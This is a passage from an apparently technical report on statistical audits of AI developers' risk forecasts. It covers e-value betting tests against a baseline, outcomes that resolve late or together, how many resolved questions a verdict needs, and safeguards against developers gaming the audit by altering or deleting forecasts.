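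A developer that knew the auditor's rule for q could pass the betting test above without randomising, by stating q as its own forecast. After 100 questions with 10 events, for example, it would say 11/120, or 9.2%. Every e-value would then be exactly 1, and the auditor's money would never grow. Vovk, Shafer and others call this approach defensive forecasting. It also works if q depends on the developer's forecast, as long as q doesn't jump as the forecast changes. At a forecast of 0%, q can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%.

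There are tests that a strategic forecaster can't pass in this way, including the one in *A nonmanipulable test*. But the forecaster has to submit a complete theory in advance, with a probability for each question after every possible history. For 20 yes-or-no questions, that is more than a million probabilities.

### Setting one forecaster against another

Comparing forecasters avoids this requirement if one of them is well informed. In 2008, Feinberg and Stewart proposed a cross-calibration test, which *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) sets out step by step. In each round, all the forecasters simultaneously announce a range for the probability, such as 0–10%. The tester then groups the rounds by the full combination of announcements. A forecaster passes if, in every combination that keeps recurring, events happen about as often as that forecaster's range implies. If the developer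 keeps announcing 0–10% when the baseline forecaster announces 20–30%, they can't both pass.

Feinberg and Stewart's theorem assumes that one forecaster knows the true probabilities and that the test continues indefinitely. That forecaster is then certain to pass, whatever the others do. An uninformed forecaster fails, however it randomises its forecasts, unless the true process belongs to a set that is small in a technical sense.

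The test can be slow to detect mistakes, or never detect them at all. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) gives an example in which two forecasters each predict an entire sequence of outcomes with certainty. One is right throughout and the other is wrong at the start, but both pass because the test ignores combinations of forecasts that don't keep recurring.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, also from 2008, would catch that mistake immediately. It takes the ratio of the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the whole sequence of outcomes, which is the running product of likelihood ratios from the earlier section on e-values. Their theorem also requires one of the two to know the true probabilities, but it needs only a fixed, finite number of rounds. The test identifies the informed forecaster with any reliability the tester chooses, unless the other's probabilities were close to the true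 ones in all but a limited number of rounds.

For an audit, half of this result follows from Ville's inequality. If the baseline always states the true probability, no strategy, including a randomised one, gives the developer a positive expected score gap on any question. The developer's e-value therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

No real baseline gives the true probabilities of AI incidents, and a developer can beat a miscalibrated baseline without learning anything about its own models' risks. Foster and Hart prove that someone who sees another forecaster's probabilities can recalibrate them using past outcomes and, in the long run, improve on that forecaster's Brier score by at least the score's calibration component. A developer that can run the same public language models as the baseline could do this. The auditor should therefore also run the calibration tests on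 the baseline and correct any bias before the audit begins.

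## Outcomes that arrive late or together

Multiplying e-values is safe if each question resolves before the forecasters lock their forecasts for the next one. Many questions about AI don't resolve in that order. A question about harm may stay open for a year while the auditor opens new ones every month, and one model release can settle a dozen capability questions on the same day.

Multiplying e-values means betting the payoff from each question on the next one. If January's question resolves in April, its payoff isn't available for February's bet, so multiplying would mean betting money the auditor doesn't yet have.

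Multiplying e-values from questions that resolve together can make false rejections much more common. In the earlier example, the baseline is 30% and the developer's probability is 10%, and the e-value is 1.125 without an event and 0.5 with one. Suppose the true probability is the break-even 20%, so that the null hypothesis is true, and five such questions depend on a single event, so that all five resolve the same way. Their product is 1.80 with probability 80% and 0.03 with probability 20%, for an expected value of 1.45. There is a 26% chance that six such groups in a row pass without an event, which would bring the product to 34, enough to reject. The auditor would therefore wrongly reject in at least 26% of audits, instead of at most 5%.

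Questions with overlapping windows cause the same problem. If the auditor asks each month whether an incident will occur in the next three months, an incident in March makes the January, February and March questions all resolve as yes. Arnold and colleagues point out that an e-value's expected value is at most 1 given what was known when the forecasts were made, but that later information can raise it above 1. For example, once the March incident has resolved January's question as yes, everyone knows that February's will resolve the same way.

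### Splitting the money into streams

For a fixed lag of h rounds, Henzi and Ziegel divide the questions into h interleaved streams. The auditor splits the first dollar equally among the streams and assigns new questions to them in rotation. By the time a stream's turn comes again, its previous question has resolved, so the auditor can multiply the e-values within that stream. The combined e-value is the average of the h products.

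In an example with a lag of 3, the auditor asks one question a month from January to September, each on a different subject and each resolving three months later. The forecasts are always 30% and 10%, and only the event in May's question happens.

| Stream | Months | E-values | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January, April, July | 1.125 × 1.125 × 1.125 | 1.424 |
| 2 | February, May, August | 1.125 × 0.5 × 1.125 | 0.633 |
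| 3 | March, June, September | 1.125 × 1.125 × 1.125 | 1.424 |

The average is 1.16, whereas multiplying all nine would have given 1.28. The difference grows over a longer audit because each stream compounds only a third of the questions. If no events happened, the auditor would need 77 of these questions to reach an e-value of 20, compared with 26 if each resolved before the next was locked.

Splitting the data into streams can also make it take longer to learn how much to stake. For one inflation model, Grob and colleagues set the first ten e-values in every stream to 1 while they estimated how to bet. At a 12-month horizon, their 175 months of euro-area data gave each stream fewer than 15 forecasts, which left fewer than five to bet on. An auditor can reduce this problem by using resolved questions from all the streams to set the stakes in each one, which Henzi and Ziegel's proof allows.

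Using streams also changes the meaning of a test of average performance. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024), the null hypothesis is that the baseline is at least as good on average within every stream. Rejecting it at lag 3 shows only that the developer has been ahead on average in at least one stream, perhaps the one with the January, April, July and October questions.

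### Stopping while bets are open

When each question resolves before the next is locked, the auditor can stop by placing no more bets. At lag 3, two earlier bets are still open when the auditor decides to stop, and the auditor can't withdraw them. Henzi and Ziegel's guarantee applies to the average only after those bets have resolved.

A small example at lag 2 shows why. Two questions depend on the same event, with the usual forecasts and a true probability of 20%, and the first resolves a month before the second. The auditor plans to stop immediately if the first resolves as yes and otherwise wait for the second. Stopping after a yes leaves one stream at 0.5 and the other at 1, an average of 0.75, because it leaves out the second bet, which is already certain to lose. Waiting after a no gives an average of 1.125. The expected value is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1.05, which is above 1 even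 though the null hypothesis is true.

Under Henzi and Ziegel's cautious stopping rule, the auditor assumes that every open bet will lose as much as it can. A bet with stake λ leaves at least 1 − λ of the stream's money, and each stream has at most one bet open. The auditor therefore multiplies the current average by the smallest value of 1 − λ among the open bets and stops when the result reaches 20. With stakes of 0.5, the average has to reach 40.

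How much this rule raises the threshold depends on how much of the money the auditor could lose. If the developer gives a harm 0.01%, the baseline gives it 1%, and the auditor bets on the developer's figure under the Brier score, only 2% of the money would be left if the harm occurred. The average would then have to exceed 1,000. An auditor betting against the developer on the same question loses only about 1% if the harm doesn't occur, so the threshold hardly changes. Limiting λ to 0.5 keeps the threshold at 40 or below, but it can make the evidence grow more slowly.

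Arnold and colleagues use a correction that depends on the lag, h. The auditor averages the highest value each stream has reached so far, divides by e × ln h (where e is the constant 2.718), and rejects the null hypothesis if the result is at least 20. At lag 2 the divisor is 1.88, which is slightly too small to guarantee the error rate in general, so the auditor should divide by 2. The average must then be at least 40 to reject, which requires at least one of the two streams to have reached 40. By Ville's inequality, each stream has at most a 2.5% chance of ever doing so if the null hypothesis is true, so the chance of a false rejection is at most 5%.

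| Lag | Largest stake on an open bet | Cautious rule: current average needed | Lag correction: average peak needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 200 | 60 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 40 | 135 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 200 | 135 |

The lag correction is a little less demanding than these numbers suggest, because a stream that has fallen still counts at its peak. For most audits I would limit the stakes and use the cautious rule, especially at long lags. The auditor has to choose between the two in advance, because using whichever rejects first would allow two chances of a false rejection.

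The lag correction gives a valid test, but the corrected number is not an e-value. Choe and Ramdas explain why using filtrations, which are records of what is known at each point in time. Each stream's e-process is valid for someone who receives information only on that stream's dates, but a real auditor sees all the streams. Choe and Ramdas prove that a limit on the probability of a false rejection still holds for someone with more information, whereas a limit on an expected value may not.

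To get an e-value that is valid for the real auditor, they apply a function called an adjuster to each stream's peak m before averaging. Their default is

A(m) = (m − 1 − ln m) / (ln m)².

A peak of 100 then counts as 4.5, and a peak of 1,000 counts as 20.8. These are large reductions, but the method they published in 2023 would give only 9.7 for three streams that had all peaked at 1,000. In their simulation at lag 3, the new method's values stayed larger than the old one's by a roughly constant factor. They also prove that any increasing function of the peak that works for every e-process must be an adjuster.

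An auditor who limits the stakes can usually do better. Arnold and colleagues note that the discount in the cautious rule also produces a valid e-process. If three streams are currently at 1,000 and no stake is above 0.5, they would count as at least 500.

### How much evidence the delay costs

Henzi and Ziegel simulated two ideal forecasters, one of whom always had information one round newer. At lag 1, their e-values detected the better forecaster less often than the Diebold–Mariano test did, and the gap widened at lags 2 and 3. The bets used the correct probabilities throughout, so poor betting didn't cause the gap.

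Their rain forecasts for Frankfurt show a similar loss. The table compares the specialised method with its simplified version.

| Days ahead | Specialised method's lead in Brier score | E-value | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 2,400 | 0.000003 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 250 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 27 | 0.000005 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 5.5 | 0.00006 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.005 |

The lead was largest at three days, but the three-day e-value was only about 1/90 of the one-day e-value. Henzi and Ziegel attribute the decline to how they combine e-values at longer lags.

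In the inflation study, the highest e-value against a rolling average of past US inflation fell from about 10³⁴ for forecasts one month ahead to 3 million at six months and 3,500 at 12 months. The full-sample test rejected that model's calibration at every horizon, with a p-value of practically zero. E-values can still be high at long horizons when a model's errors are very large. For one of the US Bayesian models, the highest e-value was about 10³⁰ at one month and 10³⁶ at 12 months.

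### Questions settled by the same event

For questions that open and resolve together, streams don't help, but the auditor can average the e-values. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), a review of statistical methods in physics, states that a weighted average of e-values is an e-value however they depend on one another, while the product rule requires independence. The auditor must fix the weights in advance, and they must add up to 1. Five questions with e-values of 1.125 each therefore give a combined e-value of 1.125, not the 1.80 that multiplying them would give. If one of the five had gone against the developer, the average would be exactly 1.

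*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) uses a sequential test for grouped data that counts clusters instead of individual rows. An auditor with 100 questions settled by five model releases should likewise treat them as five pieces of evidence.

When writing each question, the auditor should record which event will settle it, and put questions with the same event in one group. If it is unclear whether two questions belong together, they should go in the same group. A year's capability questions might look like this:

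| Group | Questions | Forecasts locked | Settled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five about the spring model's test scores | January | The model's release in April |
| B | Four about the autumn model's test scores | May | The model's release in September |
| C | Three about the best scores of any model that year | January | The end of the year |

The auditor averages the e-values within each group. Group A resolves before the forecasts for group B are locked, so the auditor can multiply the two averages. The spring results may well predict the autumn ones, but that does no harm because both forecasters have seen the spring results by May. Group C is open all year, so it needs its own stream with half of the starting money. If each of the 12 questions has an e-value of 1.125, the result is (1.125² + 1.125)/2 = 1.20. Multiplying all 12 would give 4.11.

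Within a stream, the auditor should first divide the money between events that are open at the same time, then divide each event's share between the questions about it. If every question got equal weight instead, someone who wrote 20 questions about one release and one about another would put 95% of the money on the first release.

### Irregular dates

Release dates slip, so real audits rarely have a fixed lag. If the spring model in the table came out in June, group A would still be open in May, and the auditor couldn't use group A's money for group B. The auditor could assume the longest plausible lag for every question, but much of the money would then go unused while waiting.

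A more flexible method is to keep all the money in one pot and record how much of it is at risk. A $1 bet with λ = 0.3 puts 30 cents at risk and leaves 70 cents for other bets. The auditor can bet only money that is not already at risk, and counts winnings only when a question resolves. If the null hypothesis is true, each bet has an expected profit of zero or less when the auditor places it. The expected value of the pot after all open bets have resolved is therefore at most $1, whatever order they resolve in and however they depend on one another. To stop early, the auditor uses the cautious rule without a fixed lag, ignoring the money at risk and rejecting the null hypothesis once the rest reaches $20.

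One pot works particularly well for rare harms. Suppose 12 harm questions are open at once, the developer gives each 0.01%, and the baseline gives each 1%. The auditor runs the earlier test of whether the developer is at least as good under all proper scores. Each bet in that test risks about 1% of the money, and an event multiplies the money by 100. With 12 separate streams, one event would bring the average to only 9.2 times the starting money. With one pot, the auditor can place all 12 bets at full size because together they risk only 12% of the money, and one event would bring the total to about 100 times the starting money.

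### Forecasts revised every month

Both forecasters may want to update their probabilities while a question is open. If they do so every month for a year, one outcome settles all 12 pairs of forecasts, so the pairs form a single group. Twelve e-values of 1.125 again count as one e-value of 1.125. If one forecaster misses a month, its previous forecast should stand.

The auditor has to set each month's weight at the start. Suppose each month gets one twelfth, the usual forecasts stay at 30% and 10%, and the event happens in June, after six pairs of forecasts. Each of those pairs has a value of 0.5, and the six unused months keep their value of 1, so the e-value is (6 × 0.5 + 6 × 1)/12 = 0.75. Averaging only the forecasts that were made can push the expected value above 1, because their number depends on when the event happens.

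The auditor can get more evidence from the same year by opening a new question for each one-month window, as described earlier. If each question resolves before the forecasters lock the next month's forecasts, the auditor can multiply the e-values. Late reports make this difficult. If the auditor accepts evidence for three months after each window closes, January's question resolves at the end of April, so May's is the first question whose e-value can be multiplied by January's, a lag of 4. A shorter evidence period would reduce the lag, but the auditor would miss incidents that take longer to come to light.

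## How many resolved questions a verdict takes

Before starting an audit, the auditor should work out whether it could reach a verdict soon enough to be useful. Some comparisons take less than a year's worth of questions, and others would take centuries' worth.

### The growth rate

An auditor who multiplies e-values is adding up their logarithms, so the product reaches 20 when the logarithms add up to ln 20, which is about 3.0. Write κ for the break-even probability, as before, and suppose that the auditor bets on the true probability, π. The e-value is then π/κ if the event happens and (1 − π)/(1 − κ) if it doesn't. Its average logarithm is

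K = π ln(π/κ) + (1 − π) ln[(1 − π)/(1 − κ)].

Statisticians call K the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from κ. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The auditor therefore needs about

3.0 / K

questions to reach an e-value of 20. Here are some examples under the Brier score, where κ is the midpoint of the two forecasts. The developer is exactly right in each, and the auditor bets on the developer's number.

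| Developer | Baseline | Growth per question, K | Questions needed | Events by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0367 | 82 | 8 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.0216 | 139 | 97 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0039 | 764 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.00031 | 9,700 | 10 |

In the first and last rows, the baseline is three times too high. The last row requires over a hundred times as many questions as the first, but about the same number of events. When probabilities are small, K is roughly κ(1 − r + r ln r), where r is π/κ. Making both forecasts ten times smaller leaves r unchanged and divides K by ten, so the auditor needs ten times as many questions.

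A better test wouldn't reduce the number of questions much. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that if a test has a 5% error rate and is sure to eventually reject a false null hypothesis, it needs at least ln(20)/K observations on average to do so. Their proof assumes independent observations from a single distribution. If an audit mixes different kinds of questions, using the average K in this formula gives a reasonable estimate of the number needed, but not a guaranteed minimum.

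The number of questions an audit needs depends heavily on luck. With forecasts of 0.10 and 0.30 and a correct developer, about half of audits would reach the threshold of 20 within roughly 60 questions, but about one in ten would still be short of it after 150. Raising the threshold from 20 to 100 increases the average number of questions only from 82 to 126, because that number grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

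The assumption that the developer is exactly right matters much more. If the developer gives 10%, the baseline gives 30% and the true probability is 15%, the developer is still the better forecaster, but the auditor needs about 358 questions, even when betting on the correct 15%. If the true probability is 19%, the auditor needs about 9,500.

### Compared with a single look

The test needs this many questions partly because it lets the auditor stop at any time. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers how often a forecaster who is 10 percentage points off on every question would beat one who knows the true probabilities. For events with a true probability of 50%, this happens about 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% over 400. At 400 questions, the better forecaster's expected lead is two standard deviations, so an auditor who looked only then and required a lead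 of at least two standard deviations would have an even chance of seeing one. Reaching an e-value of 20 takes about 600 questions on average for the same two forecasters.

MacKay also gives a rough check that doesn't require the true probabilities. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference in their average Brier scores over n questions is at most δ/√n. For forecasts that differ by 0.1, two standard deviations are at most 0.02 after 100 questions. MacKay won a departmental tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, finishing 0.002 ahead of a colleague who had been submitting the bookmakers' probabilities. MacKay concludes that luck probably decided the result.

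### A record of 40 questions

Suppose that an auditor has a record of 40 questions, resolved one after another. The auditor bets on the developer's probability each time.

| Questions | Developer | Baseline | Events | E-value | Total score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2 | 2.08 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 7 | 1.24 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.02 |
| All 40 | | | 9 | 3.0 | 1.22 |

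Events happened on exactly 10% of the questions to which the developer gave a 10% probability and 70% of those to which it gave 70%. Even with this perfect calibration, the e-value is only 3.0, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.33. Henzi and Ziegel quote a scale from Vovk and Wang on which an e-value between 1 and 3.16 is poor evidence.

At this rate, the auditor would need about 109 questions to reach an e-value of 20. That estimate is slightly optimistic, because the e-value grew faster than average over the last ten questions, none of which had an event. With average growth on those ten, the auditor would need about 121 questions. If an event had occurred on one of the ten, the e-value for the whole record would be 1.7.

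The first 20 questions account for two-thirds of the growth, and the ten rare harms account for about a seventh, even with lucky outcomes. If the audit continued this way and verified the developer, the verdict would mostly reflect events with probabilities of 10% and 70%, and readers would learn little from it about the 2% harms.

The evidence against the average-null is weaker still. Suppose that the auditor uses Choe and Ramdas's e-process, with the average gap so far as each guess. If all that the auditor knows in advance is that Brier gaps lie between −1 and 1, a gap and its guess could be as much as 2 apart, so c is 2 and the stake λ has to be below 0.5. With λ = 0.4, the price ψ(λ) is 0.202. The gaps add up to 1.22, and their squared distances from the guesses add up to about 0.67. The e-value is therefore

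exp(0.4 × 1.22 − 0.202 × 0.67) = 1.4.

At that rate, the auditor would need about 340 questions to reach an e-value of 20, and about 420 to reach the 40 required for a verdict of "verified" from the confidence sequence.

Tighter limits on the gaps help most with rare events. For the harms with forecasts of 2% and 5%, again assuming the developer is right, rejecting the average-null takes about 4,200 questions with a guess of zero, no limit on the forecasts and the best available stake. That falls to about 1,300 if both sides agree beforehand never to forecast more than 10% on these questions. Rejecting the always-null takes 764.

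### One catastrophe forecast a year

Now suppose the developer gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.01% each year and the baseline gives it 1%. The auditor gets one outcome a year and bets on the developer's figure. Under the Brier score, the break-even probability is 0.505%, so each year without a catastrophe multiplies the e-value by 0.9999/0.99495, or about 1.005. The e-value is 1.16 after 30 such years and reaches 20 after about 600.

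A single catastrophe would cut the e-value to about a fiftieth, and the auditor would need roughly 790 more quiet years to make up the loss. Other null hypotheses change the wait, but not enough to matter to anyone alive:

| The baseline is at least as good under | Quiet years to reach 20 | One event multiplies the e-value by |
|---|---|---|
| All proper scores | 302 | 0.01 |
| The Brier score | 604 | 0.02 |
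| The logarithmic score | 1,456 | 0.05 |

The developer waits longest under the logarithmic score, which is otherwise the better choice for severe harms. Its break-even probability is only 0.216%, so the auditor has to rule out much smaller risks before concluding that the developer is better. Staking everything under the Brier score would shorten the wait by only about 12 years, and a single event would then end the test.

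A record of years without the forecast event can't justify trust in a developer's figure such as 0.01%, and it can only count against the baseline's 1%.

### Auditing calibration when errors are rare

Researchers who test the calibration of AI models have a similar problem. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) studies how many labelled answers an auditor needs to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A labelled answer is one that somebody has marked right or wrong, so it corresponds to a resolved question.

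The quantity to estimate is the calibration error defined earlier, with the model's confidence in place of the forecast. Let ε be the model's error rate and m the number of labelled answers, and let L limit how sharply miscalibration can change from one confidence level to the next. Wang derives a floor on the error of any estimate, which is proportional to

(Lε/m)^(1/3),

apart from a logarithmic factor that the proof leaves open. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes eight times as many answers. Estimating the calibration error to within δ takes about Lε/δ³ answers, or 10,000 for a model that is wrong 1% of the time, with L = 1 and δ equal to one percentage point.

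Detecting miscalibration takes far fewer answers than measuring it. When the miscalibration δ is as large as the error rate ε, Wang puts the point where it becomes detectable at about 1/ε answers. With a 1% error rate, that is 100 answers, in which the auditor would expect to see one error. An auditor who checks repeatedly needs at least about ε ln(1/α)/δ² answers, or 300 with a false-alarm rate α of 5%.

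An actual test would need more questions than that minimum. If a developer says 1% and the truth is 2%, K is 0.0039, so an auditor who bets on the correct 2% needs about 770 questions. This differs from the minimum partly because Wang's approximation to the Kullback-Leibler divergence omits a factor of one half.

Wang checked the theory on six language models and five multiple-choice tests with about 27,000 questions. On the largest test, MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, Llama-3.1-405B got 16% wrong, and the floor for its calibration error was about 0.025. The formula predicts a floor of 0.016 to 0.018 on the same test for a model with a 5% error rate. As models improve, the floor falls more slowly than the error rate. Wang also surveyed 11 well-known benchmarks and found that the typically claimed improvements were smaller than the floor on seven of them.

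If an auditor can choose which confidence levels to test, the floor drops to a level proportional to √(ε/m) and no longer depends on L. With 2,000 MMLU questions chosen this way, the estimates for three models were off by 0.008 to 0.009.

These figures don't transfer directly to an audit of a developer's risk forecasts. The theory assumes independent answers, and a tester can collect more labels for a benchmark but can't collect more AI incidents than occur. The cube-root rate is also specific to calibration error, which averages absolute distances. An average score gap doesn't use absolute values, so its error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, and halving that error takes four times as many questions rather than eight. If the aim is to decide whose probabilities to use, comparing the developer with a baseline usually takes fewer questions than measuring its calibration.

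### Questions on intermediate steps

The most promising way to reach a verdict sooner is to ask about the steps that lead to a harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a cyberattack scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that each tactic in the attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts estimate each part, and a simulation combines the estimates into an overall risk. An auditor could turn many of these parts into questions.

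Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps in a row. The developer gives each step a 10% chance if the previous one has happened, and the baseline gives each 30%. Their probabilities for the catastrophe are then 0.01% and 0.81%. If the developer is right and the auditor asks only about the catastrophe, the e-value takes about 820 rounds to reach 20. If the auditor asks about every step, it takes about 74 rounds.

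Nearly all of that gain comes from the first step, which needs 82 rounds by itself. The second step is tested only in the one round in ten when the first has happened, and the fourth in one round in a thousand. A developer could therefore be right about the first three steps, give the last one 10% when the truth is 90%, and win the audit while understating the probability of catastrophe ninefold. To avoid this, the auditor should look for ways to test the later steps separately, for example by giving a model the access an attacker would have after the earlier steps. If all four steps could be tested separately in every round, about 20 rounds would be enough.

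Success on the steps also has to be combined into a claim about the harm, and that part remains hard to check. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there are few data on harms that can be linked directly to AI, so their models are difficult to validate. They don't claim the method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption.

### More questions a year

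Forecasting tournaments give an idea of how many questions an organiser can manage. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, posed about 100 to 150 questions a year in the tournament it started in 2011. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulates tournaments of 100 questions, which it treats as roughly the size of a real one. At IARPA's pace, an auditor could collect the 82 questions in the first table within a year. Collecting the 764 would take five to eight years, and the 9,700 would take 65 to 97.

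Questions about long-term risks resolve more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk in 2022, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report on those 38 questions, covers outcomes up to mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. However, 38 questions are too few to rule out a real difference. If two forecasters typically differ by 10 percentage points, chance alone could produce a gap of 0.03 in their average Brier scores, three times the expected lead if one of them were exactly right.

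Splitting the same risk into shorter windows produces more questions but hardly any more evidence. Suppose the developer gives a harm a 2% chance per year, the baseline gives it 5%, and the developer is right. With one yearly question about one company, the auditor needs 764 years to reach a verdict. With monthly questions, the probabilities fall to about 0.17% and 0.43%, and the auditor needs about 9,000 questions, which still takes about 750 years.

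The auditor gains more by adding companies, models or types of incident, as long as the outcomes don't all depend on the same event. Lowering the severity threshold also helps. If smaller incidents are ten times as common, and one forecast rises from 0.1% to 1% and the other from 0.3% to 3%, the number of questions needed falls from 9,700 to about 960, but the questions then cover incidents less like a catastrophe.

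### Better bets

When the auditor bets on η and the truth is π, the average growth per question is K minus the divergence of π from η. A bad bet can use up all the growth. With forecasts of 10% and 30%, the average number of questions needed is as follows:

| True probability | Bet on 10% | Bet on 15% | Half the money on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 | 116 | at most about 101 |
| 15% | evidence shrinks | 358 | at most about 441 |

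Splitting the money equally between two bets protects against choosing the wrong one and adds few questions. The total reaches 20 once the better bet has multiplied its half by 40, which takes 19 more questions in the first row and 83 more in the second than multiplying it by 20. Henzi and Ziegel tried something similar in their simulations, with five bets equally spaced between the break-even probability and the favoured forecast. The combined bet had power close to that of betting on the true probability, which no auditor would know.

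Better betting makes sense for an auditor who is unsure how accurate the developer is, but it can't reduce the number of resolved questions the audit needs below ln(20)/K.

### Questions where the two sides disagree

The auditor needs fewer questions when the developer's and baseline's forecasts are further apart. If the developer correctly forecasts 10%, the auditor needs about 275 questions when the baseline forecast is 20%, 82 when it is 30% and 26 when it is 50%. When the forecasts are close together, halving the distance between them roughly quadruples the number of questions.

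To make use of this, the auditor could collect preliminary forecasts on several hundred draft questions and keep those with the largest differences between the developer's and the baseline's probabilities. The auditor must fix the rule for keeping questions before any outcome is known. Dropping questions on which the forecasters agree saves the work of resolving them but doesn't make the product of the e-values grow faster, because the dropped e-values are close to 1. The product grows faster when the auditor replaces those questions with ones on which the forecasters disagree. The verdict then applies only to contested questions, and a developer that wins on those may have no advantage on the rest.

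The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their beliefs about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. A concerned group put that chance at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

An auditor could borrow questions from such an exercise, but should check the forecasts on each one first. Two people can agree that an event has a 10% chance by 2030 and still disagree about what it would imply for 2100. Because their forecasts for 2030 match, that question would have an e-value of exactly 1 whatever happened. The most useful questions for an audit are those that both sides consider relevant to the catastrophe and on which their probabilities for 2030 are far apart.

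## Assumptions dropped, assumptions kept, and ways to game the test

Even with good questions and enough resolved outcomes, an auditor can reach a wrong verdict if an assumption behind the test fails. The classical tests for comparing forecasters rely on assumptions about the world, and AI progress violates most of them. The e-value tests depend mainly on how people run the audit, which the auditor can partly control but the developer may try to exploit.

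### What the classical tests assume

The Diebold–Mariano test assumes that the score gap is stationary, meaning its average and variability never change and the correlation between two gaps depends only on how far apart they are in time. This assumption doesn't hold for AI, where the best score on FrontierMath more than doubled in under a year and developers keep replacing their models. A developer might forecast well until a new training method arrives, then forecast badly.

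Giacomini and White's 2006 test allows conditions to change, but, as Choe and Ramdas explain, it limits both forecasters to a fixed window of past data and assumes that events far apart in time are nearly independent. A developer's staff, however, can remember events from more than two years ago, and a flaw in one widely used model can cause incidents at many companies for as long as they run it. A 2011 method by Lai and colleagues allows the average gap to drift, but it still relies on a large sample and a single planned analysis.

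These tests need large samples because they use a bell curve to approximate the chance variation in the average gap. With 100 harm questions at a true probability of 2%, there is a 13% chance of no events and a 27% chance of exactly one, so the average gap has only a few likely values and a bell curve fits it badly. Henzi and Ziegel add that the method of estimating the variability can dramatically affect whether such a test keeps its error rate.

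The last assumption is that the sample size is fixed in advance. Choe and Ramdas simulated an optimist and a pessimist whose forecasts were always equally far from the truth, so both tests' other assumptions held. When they checked the p-values after every round, the chance of at least one false rejection passed 5% after roughly 100 rounds for the Diebold–Mariano test and roughly 1,000 for Giacomini and White's, and kept rising.

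| Test | Conditions may change over time | Dependence must fade | Needs a large sample | Allows stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano | no | yes | yes | no |
| Giacomini–White | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Henzi and Ziegel (always-null) | yes | no | no | yes |
| Choe and Ramdas (average-null) | yes | no | no | yes |

The e-value tests avoid these assumptions because they bet on one question at a time, given everything that happened before it. Choe and Ramdas's test does need a limit on the score gap, but the limit can differ between questions if the auditor knows it beforehand.

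This freedom usually reduces the test's power, but not always by much. In another of Choe and Ramdas's simulations, two forecasters performed about equally well for roughly 7,000 rounds, until a sudden change gave one of them the lead. The e-value tests detected the lead almost as quickly as the classical ones did.

### Fixing the forecasts, the bets and the hypothesis

Both sides must lock their forecasts before the outcomes are known. Otherwise, a developer could improve its result just by replacing each losing forecast with the baseline's number, which makes the e-value for that question exactly 1 and so has the same effect as dropping the question. To prevent this, both sides can deposit their forecasts with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the forecasts.

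The auditor also has to fix in advance the rule for placing bets, ideally as a published program, and the null hypothesis, which is easier to overlook. The earlier record of 40 questions gave an e-value of 3.0 against the hypothesis that the baseline is always at least as good under the Brier score. The same 40 outcomes give 31.8 against the hypothesis that it is always at least as good under every proper score. Both calculations are correct, so a developer that chose between them after seeing the results could announce that it had passed the threshold of 20 without altering any data.

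An auditor who wants to test both hypotheses can bet half of the starting dollar against each. This gives 17.4, which is evidence that at least one of the two is false.

### Counting every question

Deleting questions works even better. The developer lost five of the 40 questions: two events it had given a 10% chance happened, and three it had given a 70% chance did not.

| Record | Questions | Events | E-value |
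|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 40 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Without the two events given 10% | 38 | 7 | 12.1 |
| Also without the three non-events given 70% | 35 | 7 | 28.6 |

Removing an eighth of the questions turns weak evidence into a rejection. Deleting questions can also produce a rejection for a developer that is no better than the baseline. Suppose the true probability is at the break-even point on all 40 questions, and the developer can delete every question it loses. Its combined e-value would then reach 20 in about 47% of audits. In a longer audit it would almost certainly reach 20, because the remaining e-values are all above 1.

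The edited record might not look suspicious. None of the 18 events given a 10% probability happened, which would occur 15% of the time if those forecasts were right. All seven events given 70% happened, which would occur 8% of the time if those forecasts were right. A reader would have to notice both results to suspect that something was missing.

Questions can also go missing without anyone cheating. A resolver may cancel one because the evidence is ambiguous, or a company may stop publishing a test result after a bad score. If cancellations are more common when the developer is losing, they bias the record just as deletions do. The safest remedy is to number every question on the locking date and score any that later goes missing as if it had the worse outcome for the developer. This can't overstate the evidence for the developer. With five missing questions in the example, it would restore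 the e-value of 3.0.

Choe and Ramdas's test still applies when questions are selected by a rule fixed beforehand, but only to the average gap over the selected questions. The same is true when the developer declines some questions before their outcomes are known, although it could then answer only questions on the subjects it knows best. The auditor should therefore write the questions and report how many the developer declined.

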